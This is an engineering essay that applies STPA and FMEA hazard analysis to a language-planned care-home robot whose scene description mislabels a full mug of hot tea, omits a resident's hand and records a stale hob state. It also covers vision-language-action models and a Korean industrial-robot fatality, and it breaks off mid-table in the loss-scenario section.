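# Hazard analysis of the link between robot perception and a language planner, using STPA and FMEA

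## The robot, its scene description and the two methods

In hazard analysis, safety engineers work out how a machine could hurt someone. They have used it for decades on aircraft, chemical plants and cars. Robots that take their orders from a language model are a more recent subject, and a rather awkward one to analyse. The model cannot sense the room itself, so it plans from a description that other software compiles from camera images. That software was trained on data and sometimes makes mistakes, which can cause an otherwise sensible plan to injure someone, for example by scalding them.

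Engineers can use two established methods for this problem. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) lists the ways each part can fail and traces the effects up to the whole system. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from an injury and works down to the commands that could cause it. Very little published work applies either method to the link between perception and a language planner. Most of the definitions come from work on cars and aircraft, so engineers need to take some care when applying them to an indoor robot.

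### From camera image to motion

The robot's camera delivers colour images, usually with depth data, and learned perception software finds the objects in them. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that learn, describes a common arrangement in which one network draws a box around whatever matches a phrase such as "white mug", and another trims the box to the object's outline. The depth data then gives the object's position. Further steps add its state (empty, open, switched off) and its relations to other objects (on the table, inside the rack). Perception passes the result, called the scene description, to the planner. The scene description lists objects, positions, states, relations and people, with a confidence value and a time stamp for each entry.

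A robot cannot see a whole room at once, so many entries in its scene description record things the camera saw a while ago. Keeping these entries current is hard. Gao and colleagues report on DynaMem, a system that timestamps its map entries and deletes an object when the depth camera finds free space where it used to be. In rooms where objects move, DynaMem completed 70% of its pick-and-drop tasks, compared with 30% for an earlier system with a fixed map. However, its map still shows a moved object at its old position until the camera covers that spot again.

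The language planner is a language model or vision-language model that receives an instruction and the scene description and returns a sequence of skill calls. A skill is a ready-made behaviour, such as picking up a named object. SayCan, an early planner of this kind, gives each available skill one score for how well it suits the instruction and another for how likely the robot is to complete it from its current state. SayPlan gives the language model a map of a whole building as a graph of rooms and objects. In Code as Policies, the model writes a short program that calls perception and control functions. In Inner Monologue, the planner receives new scene descriptions and reports of success or failure during the task.

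Motion is the last stage. Each skill has its own controller, which computes a path for the arm and sends commands to the joints many times a second. A language model may need seconds for one decision, so it does not control the fine movement. After the model calls a skill, the skill runs on its own information until it finishes, fails or receives a new instruction.

The planner therefore has very little to check the scene description against. Gao and colleagues report a small example from ReMEmbR, a navigation system that stores what its camera has covered as written captions. When a user asked about a soda machine, the robot went to a water fountain because the caption for the fountain read "silver machine". The fountain was a reasonable choice given the stored captions.

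A vision-language-action model is a single network that maps images and an instruction to robot motion without a scene description. At each step, models such as RT-2 and OpenVLA produce six numbers for the displacement of the hand and one for the gripper. Such a network can still mistake a full mug for an empty one, so the hazard of spilling hot tea remains. But it produces no entry such as "mug, empty" that an engineer could inspect before the arm moves or replace with a false one in a test.

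Hybrid models fall between these two designs. π0.5 first writes a short subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then generates the motion for it, while GR00T N1 passes unnamed numerical features from a slow module to a fast one. A person can read a written subtask to see what the robot is about to do, but not which facts about the room led to it. An analysis of the scene description therefore applies in full only to robots that have one.

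### Clearing the table

Take an invented but ordinary case. A mobile robot with one arm works in the dining room of a care home. After tea a carer tells it to clear the table, which includes turning the mugs upside down in a rack. The rack stands on a serving counter, next to a hob. Most of the scene description is right. Three things in it are not:

| What the planner receives | What is in the room |
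|---|---|
| Mug 2: on the table, empty, confidence 0.93, seen 1 second ago | Mug 2 is full of hot tea |
| No entry | A resident's hand rests on the table beside mug 2 |
| Hob: on the counter, off, confidence 0.97, seen 12 minutes ago | A carer switched the hob on 5 minutes ago |

The planner's actions are reasonable given this information. It calls the skill that picks up mug 2 and then the one that turns it over. It sends the gripper straight to the mug because the description doesn't show anyone's hand in the way. While it fills the rack, it puts a plastic tray on the hob, which is listed as cold and is a convenient flat surface. A competent human helper who couldn't see the scene and had only this list might well do the same.

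The robot has four devices that affect its safety, none of which measures temperature. A head camera supplies the images for the scene description. A safety-rated laser scanner on the base scans a horizontal plane near the floor and stops the wheels when something comes too close. The arm is force-limited, so its joint controllers cap how hard it can push. A force sensor in the wrist measures the load in the gripper. Its reading could distinguish a full mug from an empty one, but only after the robot has lifted the mug, and only if a designer has arranged for a person or another part of the system to use the reading.

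A wrong caption for a photograph of a mug is at worst a nuisance. In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in robots with learned control, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a perception model that is harmless on a screen can be hazardous once it drives motors. An engineer therefore cannot judge from image-test accuracy, however high, how much harm the care-home robot's remaining perception errors can do, because that depends on what the planner does with them.

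### Hazard, harm and safety function

In everyday speech, the hot tea is the hazard. Safety engineers use the word more narrowly, and they do not all define it the same way.

In STPA a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are at their worst. A loss is anything that the people with a stake in the system refuse to accept: an injury, certainly, but also ruined property or a job left undone. Leveson and Thomas (2018), whose handbook is the standard guide to the method, add some rules for writing hazards down. The state must be one that the designers can control and never want to see. It must not name a component or a cause, so "the camera misses the hand" does not qualify. For the care-home robot three hazards are enough to begin with:

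- The robot releases hot liquid where it can reach a person.
- The robot presses on or strikes a person harder than that part of the body can bear.
- The robot leaves something that can melt or burn on a hot surface.

Under the worst-case clause, a robot that upends a full mug over the rack has entered a hazardous state even if nobody is standing there. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a chemical plant that releases toxic material on a day when the weather keeps it away from people. The release is still hazardous, because the designers can control it but can't control the weather.

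The car industry defines these terms differently. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Bagschik, Reschka and colleagues, 2018), a hazard study of a driverless truck that shields road workers, quotes the definitions in ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic faults in cars. ISO 26262 defines harm as "physical injury or damage to the health of persons", which excludes the melted tray. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, which fits poorly with a robot whose parts all work as designed. A later standard, ISO 21448, keeps this definition but replaces "malfunctioning" with "hazardous". The STPA definition suits the care-home robot better than either because it does not specify a cause.

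A safety function is a function whose failure would raise the risk of harm, so engineers build it to a stated level of reliability (for machinery, one of five performance levels from a to e). On the example robot, the scanner's stop and the cap on the arm's force are safety functions. The scene description is not, and it could hardly become one with present techniques. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by the US National Academies, finds that current machine-learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because they rest on statistical assumptions that discount rare events. For this robot, one such event may be a hand in a patterned sleeve, half hidden behind a teapot on a patterned tablecloth.

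### Failures and functional insufficiencies

Functional safety, the older discipline, deals with cases where the robot departs from its design. The cause may be a hardware failure, such as a cracked lens on the head camera, or a software fault, such as a programming mistake that swaps the labels "on" and "off". The usual remedies are better parts, self-tests, and a duplicate that takes over when the original breaks.

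No component has failed in the dining room. The lens is clean and the software runs as written. The camera cannot see the tea from its position because the mug has opaque sides, and the teapot hides most of the hand. The hob was in fact off when the camera last viewed it.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) calls cases like these functional insufficiencies in ISO 21448, its standard on the safety of the intended functionality of road vehicles. They are either performance insufficiencies, which are limits of technical capability such as a sensor's limited range, or insufficiencies of specification, which are gaps in what the designers asked for. The mug and hand cases are performance insufficiencies. The hob case is better read as an insufficiency of specification, because nobody specified how old an entry about a heat source may be before the planner must stop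 relying on it.

An insufficiency can remain inactive for years, because it does harm only when a particular circumstance of the scene, called a triggering condition, activates it. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the system's imperfect classification, and the triggering condition is whatever feature of the sign or its location led to the mistake. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) gives a simpler example, a sensor that cannot detect an obstacle under certain lighting. When a triggering condition activates an insufficiency in one element, that element passes on a wrong result, which ISO calls an "output insufficiency". The entry "mug 2, empty" is an example. An output insufficiency may lead to hazardous behaviour by itself or only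 together with another. Tea ends up on the resident's hand only if the scene description both lists the mug as empty and omits the hand, because a planner that had the hand on its list would have reason to keep the mug away from it.

The claim that most perception errors are of this kind rests on how engineers build detectors, since nobody seems to have counted the errors of language-planned robots by type. The National Academies report lists the reasons. Objects hide one another, and poor light leaves an image ambiguous. Training introduces further errors, because the data has gaps and wrongly drawn labels. A network trained for low average error does best on common cases and worse on unusual ones. It may also rely on the wrong clue, as did one classifier that told bears from dogs largely by the snow in the background. A care home is also what the report calls an open world, where objects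 absent from every training set will eventually turn up on the table.

A deeper reason is that a fault is a departure from a specification, and a learned component's specification is incomplete. Ordinary software has a written specification, but a learned component's specification is its set of training examples, which can't cover every possible image. When the detector calls a full mug empty, there is usually no written requirement for what it should have done with that exact image, so it hasn't departed from one.

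An incomplete specification could be classed as a design mistake, which functional safety calls a systematic fault. ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies can be read this way, but keeps them separate from systematic faults because the two call for different measures. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that developers then have to keep two sets of activities and documents consistent. The paper also finds no way, within ISO 26262 alone, to validate a safety concept when the sensors are noisy.

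For the robot, ISO's reason is the stronger one. A second head camera of the same type, fitted beside the original, would show the same opaque mug, and the detector would pass a self-test. Remedies that work well against a cracked lens do not address the unseen tea, but a reading from the wrist sensor might, as might a rule that the robot tilts every mug slowly over a sink. ISO 21448 is a standard for road vehicles and does not bind the maker of a care robot, but the distinction still applies because it depends on how learned perception works.

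### FMEA

FMEA is the older of the two methods. According to Bagschik and colleagues, the US military developed it in 1949, Ford later adapted it for cars, and an industry group consolidated the car makers' version in 1993.

In FMEA, the analyst lists the parts or functions to be examined and writes down what each is supposed to do. For each item, the analyst then lists the failure modes, which are the specific ways it can go wrong, and traces the effect of each on the next larger assembly, the finished product and the person who uses it. The analyst records causes and existing means of detection in further columns and scores each row, typically for severity, frequency and ease of detection. The team deals with the worst rows first.

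For the robot, the items are the fields of the scene description. For example, one failure mode of the field for mug 2's state is that it reads "empty" when the mug is full. At the next level up, the planner calls the skill that turns the mug over. At the level of the whole robot, the robot spills hot tea, and at the level of the user, somebody gets scalded. The word "failure" doesn't quite fit here, because nothing has failed in the sense of the previous section. FMEA still works if a failure mode means any specific way a field can be wrong, whatever the reason.

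FMEA is weak at tracing failures upward to their effects. Bagschik and colleagues point out that, for a driverless vehicle, it is hard to find a representative set of scenes in which to investigate those effects. They conclude that FMEA can give hints about how a system fails but does not cover effects on the environment. A dining room poses the same difficulty on a smaller scale. For example, describing a full mug as "empty" is harmless if the carer only asked how many mugs are on the table. FMEA also normally considers failure modes one at a time, so it can miss the combination of a full mug described as empty and a hand missing from the scene description.

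### STPA

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed STPA from the idea that many accidents in modern systems involve no broken part. The example in the handbook most like the dining room is the Mars Polar Lander. Sensors in its legs were meant to signal touchdown so that the software could shut off the descent engines, but they also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded. This behaviour was expected, but it was left out of the software requirements. The rule to cut the engines on touchdown was right, but the software registered the false signal as a landing and cut them about 40 metres above the surface.

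An STPA has four steps. First, the analysts agree on the losses they want to prevent, derive the hazards, and restate each hazard as a constraint that the system must satisfy. Second, they draw the control structure, a diagram that shows who or what controls each part of the system, with commands running down and feedback running up. Third, they identify the contexts in which giving a command, withholding it, mistiming it or holding it for the wrong duration would lead to a hazard. Fourth, they write loss scenarios that explain how a controller could come to issue such a command, or how a safe command could go wrong on its way to the motors.

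The method fits the robot because every controller in the diagram has a process model, which is the set of "beliefs" it holds about the thing it controls and its surroundings. The word implies no inner life, since even a thermostat has such a belief about the temperature. These beliefs can be wrong, as in Leveson and Thomas's example of a controller that takes a car to be in park when it is in reverse. In the dining room, the language planner is a controller, the skill calls are its commands, and the scene description supplies nearly everything in its process model about the table, the people and the hob.

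Leveson and Thomas write in the handbook that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes those methods found and many more, at a lower cost. Both advocate the method, and as evidence they cite workshop presentations without giving counts. Feng and colleagues see less of a break with the past, and place STPA within the functional-safety tradition, alongside work on hardware failures and software faults. The handbook's narrower criticism of FMEA is more persuasive. Splitting a system into parts works only if each part behaves the same alone as it does in the whole, and whether mistakenly labelling a mug "empty" is dangerous depends on what the planner was about to do with it.

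STPA quickly leads an analyst to ask how the planner could have false information about the mug, but it does not list the ways a position, time stamp or confidence value can be wrong. An FMEA of the scene description provides that list. An engineer can use STPA to find the entries on which a dangerous command depends, then focus the FMEA on those.

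## Unsafe control actions that follow from a wrong belief

An analyst carries out the first three steps of STPA to find the entries on which a dangerous command depends. Engineers have little experience of using STPA on AI systems. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried it on three, including a model that predicts sepsis in preterm infants and a text-to-image generator, and found that the main concepts and steps still applied with a few adaptations. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) observe that outside fields such as automated driving, most studies only discuss how to apply hazard analysis to software with machine-learned parts. Neither paper deals with a robot, so an analysis of the care-home robot has to rely on the handbook by Leveson and Thomas.

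### Losses and hazards

The care home, its residents and the robot's maker first agree on what they want to prevent. Three losses are enough here:

- L1: a resident or carer suffers an injury.
- L2: the home's property suffers damage.
- L3: the table stays uncleared.

Releasing hot liquid where it can reach a person (H1) and pressing on or striking a person too hard (H2) both lead to L1. Leaving something that can melt or burn on a hot surface (H3) leads to L2, and also to L1 through smoke or fire.

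If the home also makes the robot responsible for switching off a hob that nobody is using, the analysis needs a fourth hazard, H4, in which a hob stays on with nobody attending it. This hazard is easy to miss because no action by the robot causes it. A rule from Leveson and Thomas helps: every unsafe control action found later must trace to a hazard, and if one doesn't, the list of hazards is probably incomplete.

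Inverting each hazard gives a constraint, such as "the robot must not release hot liquid where it can reach a person". A constraint can also state what the robot must do if prevention fails, such as detect a spill near a person, stop and alert a carer. Constraints shouldn't name a device, because analysts who write "the robot must have a thermal camera" at this stage may overlook a cheaper solution, such as emptying every mug over a sink.

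A short list of four hazards avoids some of the problems of a long one. Leveson and Thomas advise grouping hazards once there are more than about seven to ten. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o, a language model, to help with an STPA of a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. They identified 1,159 hazards for 145 losses, then merged the hazards into 50. Generating the hazards cost less than two US dollars, but tracing 50 of them through every later step would take people a lot of time.

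### The control structure

The second step is to draw the control structure. The care-home robot's looks like this when written out as a table, with the highest authority at the top:

| Controller | Commands it gives | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Carer | Instructions to the planner; also turns the hob on and off by hand | Own view of the room; the robot's replies |
| Language planner | Skill calls | Scene description; reports that a skill succeeded or failed |
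| Skill controllers | Target motions for arm, gripper and wheels | Joint positions; wrist force |
| Joint and wheel controllers | Power to the motors | Joint angles and loads; wheel speed |
| Scanner's stop function | Stop, to the wheels only | Distance to objects in a plane near the floor |

The bottom level of the structure contains what the robot acts on: its own arm and wheels, the mugs, the tray and the hob. The scanner's stop function bypasses the planner and acts directly on the wheels, which the method allows. The structure shows which commands and feedback can pass between the parts, but a command may not arrive, or the part below may not carry it out.

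To determine what feedback a controller needs, Leveson and Thomas start with its responsibilities. They identify the information it needs to carry out each one, and then the feedback that would keep that information correct. Applied to the planner, this method reveals missing feedback before the analyst considers any perception errors. To avoid spilling hot liquid, the planner needs information on whether a mug is full and whether its contents are hot. The camera doesn't reliably provide either, and in this design the wrist sensor's reading of the mug's weight reaches the skill controller but not the planner.

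The table also lists two controllers for the hob. The carer turns the knob by hand and the robot turns it with a skill, but neither has information about the other's planned actions. Leveson and Thomas warn that such parallel control can diffuse responsibility. A carer may walk away from a lit hob because the robot usually turns it off, while the planner has the hob recorded as already off.

### Feedback or command?

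The table has no row for perception. One could argue that it should, because perception's output is in effect a control action on the planner. If the detector changes "full" to "empty", the robot turns the mug over.

The scene description is feedback, even if it triggers the planner to act, and the camera and perception software are the sensors that supply it. Leveson and Thomas use "control" to mean making purposeful decisions to achieve a goal, usually with some authority over whatever receives the command. A signal that a room is hot may trigger a controller to start a fan, but the signal is still feedback. Similarly, a detector that labels mugs has no goal concerning the table and no authority over the planner.

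Some data in this part of the robot belongs to commands. If the planner can request another camera view of the hob, that request is a command, and failing to send it can be dangerous. When the planner copies a mug's position from the scene description into a skill call, the position becomes a parameter of a command.

Analysts will sometimes get the labels wrong. Leveson and Thomas say that this usually has little effect on the results. If a team labels a command as feedback, the third step passes over it, but the fourth step asks what happens when that feedback is missing or late, and the same scenarios come out. The dining room allows a test of the claim in the opposite direction, by treating the scene description as a set of commands from perception to the planner:

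| Error | Treated as a command (third step) | Treated as feedback (fourth step) |
|---|---|---|
| Mug 2 listed as empty | Perception gives the command "mug 2 is empty" while the mug is full | Incorrect feedback explains why the planner turns over a full mug |
| Hand missing | Perception gives no command about a hand that is there | Missing feedback explains why the arm goes straight to the mug |
| Hob entry 12 minutes old | Perception gives the command "hob is on" too late | Delayed feedback explains why the tray goes on a hot hob |

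The analysis finds all three errors under either label, so the claim holds here for finding scenarios. But the "command" label adds work. The "command" that mug 2 is empty may or may not be unsafe, depending on what the planner does next, so the analysts would have to include the planner's plans in the context of every row. They would also fill in rows for entries that no dangerous command uses.

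The two models also lead to different safety constraints. If the analysis treats perception as the source of commands, perception must not report a full mug as empty, which no current detector can guarantee. If it treats perception as feedback, the constraint is that the planner must not turn over a mug that is full and hot. The designers could meet that constraint in other ways, such as having the robot weigh the mug at its wrist first.

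The claim also assumes that the team reaches the fourth step. A team that stops after the third will list dangerous commands without mentioning the detector, even if it has correctly labeled the scene description as feedback.

### Where the planner's process model sits

In an ordinary controller, an engineer can find the process model and read it. The automatic aircraft brake in the handbook's running example, for instance, has a value for whether the aircraft has landed. A language planner's beliefs, by contrast, come from the scene description, its memory of the conversation and its training.

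A scene description often arrives with other statements about the world, which are harder to inspect. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) presents SafeGate, a pipeline that screens a user's command before the robot gets a plan. SafeGate's language model receives the command, a scene description, a profile of the person the robot serves (age group, limits on mobility) and a statement of what the robot can do. An outdated profile, such as one written before the person had a stroke, is a wrong belief in the same way as a misidentified mug in the scene description.

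Conversation memory contains the carer's earlier remarks, older scene descriptions, reports from skills and the planner's own past commands. Those commands can lead to a common flaw that Leveson and Thomas describe, in which a controller assumes that an earlier command worked. Suppose the planner calls the skill that switches off the hob, but the gripper slips on the knob. Unless feedback shows that the hob is still on, the planner may keep treating it as off.

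The planner fills in whatever the prompt leaves out with general assumptions from training, for example that mugs left on a table after tea are usually empty. The robot has no temperature sensor, so a belief that the tea in mug 2 is hot can only come from general knowledge about tea or from something a person has said.

These sources can disagree because they draw on different information from different times. For example, a carer mentioned ten minutes ago that one resident was still drinking from mug 2, but the scene description now lists the mug as empty with confidence 0.93, and the planner's training makes it treat an empty mug as likely at this hour. In conventional software, an engineer writes a rule for which source takes priority. A language planner resolves the conflict inside the network as it processes the prompt and generates the next skill call, and no variable records the result.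 Adding "believe the carer over the camera" to the prompt may help, but Hong and colleagues advise treating a language model as an unreliable component, since it may not follow instructions or may invent facts.

An analyst can read what the planner received but not what it concluded from it. In practice, the analyst can assume that the planner believed the state in which its command would make sense. The fourth step of STPA covers why that state may be false.

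### Four ways for a command to be unsafe

The third step looks for unsafe control actions. Leveson and Thomas sort them into four types:

1. The controller does not give the command, and a hazard follows.
2. The controller gives the command, and a hazard follows.
3. The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The command lasts too long or stops too soon.

Leveson and Thomas call their list of unsafe control action types provably complete. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), an analysis of a robot that assists with breast screening, uses almost the same list but adds commands with inappropriate content. Leveson and Thomas treat inappropriate content as a subcategory of the second type, which covers commands with a parameter that is too large, too small or in the wrong direction.

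The table applies the types of unsafe control action to the planner's skill calls. The last column goes beyond STPA's third step by giving a belief that would make the same behaviour reasonable.

| Type | What the planner does | True state that makes it unsafe | Hazard | Belief that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | Never calls "switch off hob" | The hob is on and nobody is using it | H4 | The hob is off |
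| Given | Calls "turn over mug 2" | The mug is full of hot tea | H1 | The mug is empty |
| Given | Calls "put tray on hob" | The hob is on | H3 | The hob is off and cold |
| Given, wrong parameter | Calls "pick up mug 2" with a straight approach | A hand lies across the path | H2 | The path is clear |
| Too early | Calls "put tray on hob" just after switching it off | The hob is still hot | H3 | A hob that is off is cold |
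| Too long | Keeps "wipe table" running | A resident has put a hand in the way | H2 | Nobody is at the table |
| Too short | Ends "hold mug 2" before the mug is standing on the counter | The mug is full of hot tea | H1 | The mug is already standing |

The fourth type applies only to commands with a duration. "Turn over mug 2" is a single call that runs to its end, while "wipe table" continues until the planner cancels it. If the designers replaced "wipe table" with separate start and stop calls, the same danger would appear as a stop command given too late.

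The context of an unsafe control action must state what is actually true, because the same unsafe command can have several causes. Leveson and Thomas list it as a mistake to write the false belief into the context, as in "the planner turns over mug 2 when it wrongly believes the mug is empty". The planner might instead have the right belief about mug 2 but confuse it with mug 3, or it might never have learned to avoid spills. An analyst who writes in one cause at this stage is likely to miss the others.

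A row also stays in the table when a safeguard might prevent the harm. The arm's force limit may well keep a knock on the hand from doing harm, but the row for the straight approach remains because STPA assumes the worst case, in which the safeguard is too weak or doesn't work. The designers would in any case prefer a planner that does not move the arm into someone's hand.

Of the unsafe control actions in the table, failing to switch off the hob is the hardest to notice in a running robot. A dangerous skill call appears in the plan, where a person or a program could stop it. When the hob is left on, the plan doesn't mention it, and every step may be harmless. The planner's state lists the hob as off, so the planner neither switches it off nor checks it again. An analyst finds this omission only by checking, for each available skill, when leaving it out would be dangerous.

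### Which errors matter

Most errors in a scene description do no harm. A perception error matters for safety when the planner issues a command that is safe in the state it believes in but unsafe in the true state. Let U be the set of states in which a command is unsafe, and I the set of believed states in which the planner issues it. A pair of true state s and believed state b is dangerous when s is in U, and b is in I but not in U. If b were also in U, the command would be unsafe even by the planner's own information, which would be a planning fault that better perception would not fix.

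The test needs a list of states. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) describes a way to list them in a context table, which it credits to Thomas. Each column is a variable of the process model, and each row is one combination of values. For each row, the analyst judges whether the command would be hazardous. If the command is to turn over a mug, three yes/no variables could be whether the mug is full, whether it is hot, and whether a hand is near, which give eight states. The analyst has to make two judgments per row, because any of the eight can be the true state or the believed one.

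| Full | Hot | Hand near | If this is true, is turning it over unsafe? | If the planner believes this, does it turn the mug over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Unsafe | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | Unsafe | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Safe | No |
| Yes | No | No | Safe | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | Safe | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | Safe | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | Safe | Yes |
| No | No | No | Safe | Yes |

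"Safe" here means only that the command does not lead to H1. The second row counts as unsafe, even though no hand is near, because of the worst-case clause. The last column assumes a simple planner that turns over any mug recorded as empty and leaves the others upright, because spilling even cold tea makes a mess.

Eight true states and eight believed states make 64 pairs. The belief is correct in every field in 8 of them and wrong in at least one field in the other 56. Turning the mug over is unsafe in 2 true states. The planner turns it over in 4 believed states, none of which is among those 2, so all 2 × 4 = 8 dangerous pairs involve a wrong belief.

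In all eight pairs, the mug is full but the planner's state lists it as empty. Whether the other two fields are right does not change the verdict. In two of the pairs, the fill level is the only error, so a detector that gets everything else right can still cause the spill.

The other 48 wrong pairs do not lead to hot tea on the counter, but in 16 of them the mug is empty and the planner's state lists it as full, so the robot leaves it on the table and does not finish its job (loss L3). Tuning the detector to report "full" whenever the reading is uncertain reduces scalds but leaves more tables uncleared.

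These counts don't measure how often each error occurs. Eight of the 56 pairs are dangerous, or one in seven, but a detector that views opaque mugs from the side may produce the dangerous error more often than all the others combined. The counts also depend on how the planner behaves. A planner that turns over a mug only when the mug is recorded as empty *and* no hand is detected nearby would act in 2 believed states, which leaves 4 dangerous pairs, all with the fill field still wrong.

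The critical field can change with the command. Suppose the planner hands a mug to a resident only when it records the mug as full and cool, and that doing so is unsafe when the mug is full and hot. Then 4 pairs are dangerous, and in all of them the temperature is wrong while the fill level is right. The resident's safety therefore depends on a belief about temperature, which the scene description does not contain.

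The test also works when the planner withholds a command. The hob can be on or off, and someone may or may not be using it, which gives 4 states and 16 pairs of actual and believed states. Leaving the hob alone is unsafe only when it is on and unattended, and the planner does so whenever it believes the hob is in one of the other three states. This makes 3 pairs dangerous. In two, the planner wrongly believes the hob is off. In the third, it correctly believes the hob is on but mistakes a carer walking past for someone cooking, an error that better on/off detection alone would not fix.

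Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) proposed a similar test earlier for automated driving in *The missing link*. They define a misperception as any output of a perception component that differs from the correct output for that image. Failing to detect a vehicle may be hazardous when it is close to the car and benign when it is far away. They therefore define a "hazardous misperception pattern", which requires that the car is in a scenario where some behaviour would cause a crash and that a sequence of misperceptions causes that behaviour. In their example, a car waiting to turn left pulls out because its detector misses an oncoming vehicle over several frames.

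The definition also applies to the care home, where the scenario is a full hot mug within the gripper's reach and the misperception is a false "empty". However, a driving system perceives the road many times a second, so an error usually has to persist to cause harm. A language planner may choose its whole sequence of skill calls from a single scene description, so one false entry can be enough. Salay and colleagues also assume that every other component works as designed. With a language planner, the last column of the table above is an assumption that engineers have to test.

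### When the table gets too big

Three facts about one mug are few enough to analyze every combination. Ten yes/no facts produce 1,024 states and more than a million pairs of actual and believed states, and a table laid for tea has more than ten facts worth recording.

*A comprehensive safety engineering approach for software-intensive systems based on STPA* (2016) uses t-way combinatorial testing to handle large sets of process-model variables. Instead of checking every combination of all the variables, the analyst selects a smaller set of rows in which every combination of values for any *t* variables occurs at least once. The right *t* depends on how many values it takes to create the danger. For the mug, it takes three: truly full, truly hot, and believed empty. A two-way selection from the 64 pairs could miss that combination, but a three-way selection always includes it and needs only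 12 pairs for six yes/no variables. However, the analyst has to guess *t* beforehand, and some dangers may depend on four or five values.

No method of selecting facts from the table can make up for one that was never entered. A death in South Korea shows how serious such an omission can be, although much of the reporting described the death differently.

On 7 November 2023, an industrial robot killed a man in his forties at a bell pepper packing plant in Goseong. The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023), drawing on the Yonhap news agency, reported that the robot had "apparently failed to differentiate him" from the boxes it was handling. The Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident* stated the mistake as fact. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, lists the death as *Stacking robot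 fatally crushes employee in South Korea*. As reported, the death looks like a clear case of a fatal perception error.

The police described it differently. According to CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023), the man worked for a company that installs industrial robots and had come to check whether this one was working properly. Its arms grabbed him and pressed him against a conveyor belt. Kang Jin-gi, who headed investigations at Goseong police station, said the robot was a machine that simply moves boxes onto pallets, not an advanced robot with artificial intelligence.

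A second police official, who spoke anonymously, said that the robot's sensors detect boxes and that security footage indicated the man had moved near it carrying a box. He said it was "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box". Kim reported in *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* that early evidence pointed to human error more than to the machine. The police were still investigating possible defects then, and no final finding on the cause seems to be public.

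Where and how the man died is well established. The claim that a box in his hands triggered the robot rests on one unnamed official's interpretation of the footage. The claim that the robot mistook him for a box has the least support, and both police officials' statements count against it. The evidence does not justify citing the accident as a failure of learned perception, and no language planner was involved.

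If the unnamed official is right, the sensor correctly detected a box in front of the robot, but the robot had no way to represent a person holding it. A box on its own and a box in a man's hands produced the same believed state, "box present", in which gripping is safe. By the test above, these two situations are a dangerous pair even though no field was wrong, so a better box detector would have made no difference. The care-home robot would have the same problem if its designers had left people out of the scene description, or had included whole people but not hands.

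### When there is no scene description

A vision-language-action model merges perception, planner and skill controllers into one box of the control structure. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a probability distribution over the next action, given the instruction, the images so far and sometimes the robot's joint readings. The carer's instructions still enter at the top, motion commands still leave at the bottom, and the scanner can still stop the wheels.

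The losses, the hazards and most of the table of unsafe control actions still apply after this change, because the rule requires contexts to state what is true. For example, "The robot turns over mug 2 while the mug is full of hot tea" describes a danger whatever is inside the box. Only the column of beliefs and the 64 pairs must be removed, since there is no longer an entry to compare with the truth.

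Individual commands are harder to identify in the network's output. A skill call has a name and a time when the planner issues it, but the network emits a stream of small movements, which an observer interprets as turning the mug. Some models also produce a chunk, a sequence of future movements based on one observation. Because a chunk has a duration, it can run too long, for instance when a resident reaches across the table after the network has received its last image.

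In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) adapted STPA to networks of this kind, using the example of a drone that learned by trial and error to carry a package through a forest. They kept the first step of STPA but divided the mission into phases instead of using a control structure: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. They propose to look for unsafe actions by experiment, adding noise to the sensor data, blocking up to half the field of view, or delaying images by up to five frames. This testing can show that certain conditions go together with unsafe behaviour but cannot fully explain why, and Senczyszyn and colleagues do not claim that it gives any guarantee.

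For the mug, the phases might be reaching, lifting, carrying and tilting. Engineers could set up each of the eight true states and record whether the robot tilts the mug. If it tilts a full, hot one, they have found an unsafe control action but not its cause. The network may have failed to detect the tea, or it may have detected the tea but never learned to avoid spilling it. Better images might fix the first problem and different training the second, but the engineers can't tell from this test which is needed. If the system produced a scene description, they could check the entry for mug 2 to see whether the tea had been detected.

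Judging by behaviour catches some things that a list of entries would not. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a safety benchmark for these models, scores force, heat and spatial limits separately at each moment. In one run, a robot arm completed its task of lifting a pot, but it crossed a hard spatial boundary near the middle of the episode and stayed in the outer part of a heat hazard zone for some time. A test that recorded only task completion would have counted the run as a success. The heat score requires somebody to define the zone beforehand, however, and in the dining room the robot's only record of the hob is that it is off.

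## How the planner comes to act on a wrong belief

To prevent a dangerous command, such as turning over a mug of hot tea, designers need to know why the planner would give it. "The camera got it wrong" is too vague to design against. Analysts identify the causes in STPA's fourth step by writing loss scenarios.

Building loss scenarios, the last of STPA's four steps, has a reputation for being the least structured. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2024) quotes the complaint that it "feels ad-hoc" compared with the strict format for unsafe control actions. Thomas, who co-wrote the STPA handbook, sets out a similar format for loss scenarios in these slides.

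### Four places to look

The analyst takes one unsafe control action and asks where in the control loop the trouble begins. It can begin in the controller, in the feedback, on the path from the controller to whatever it controls, or in the controlled thing itself. For each place Thomas provides a sentence with blanks that fixes what went in and what came out. For "the planner turns over mug 2 while it is full of hot tea", the completed form looks like this:

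| Where the trouble begins | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
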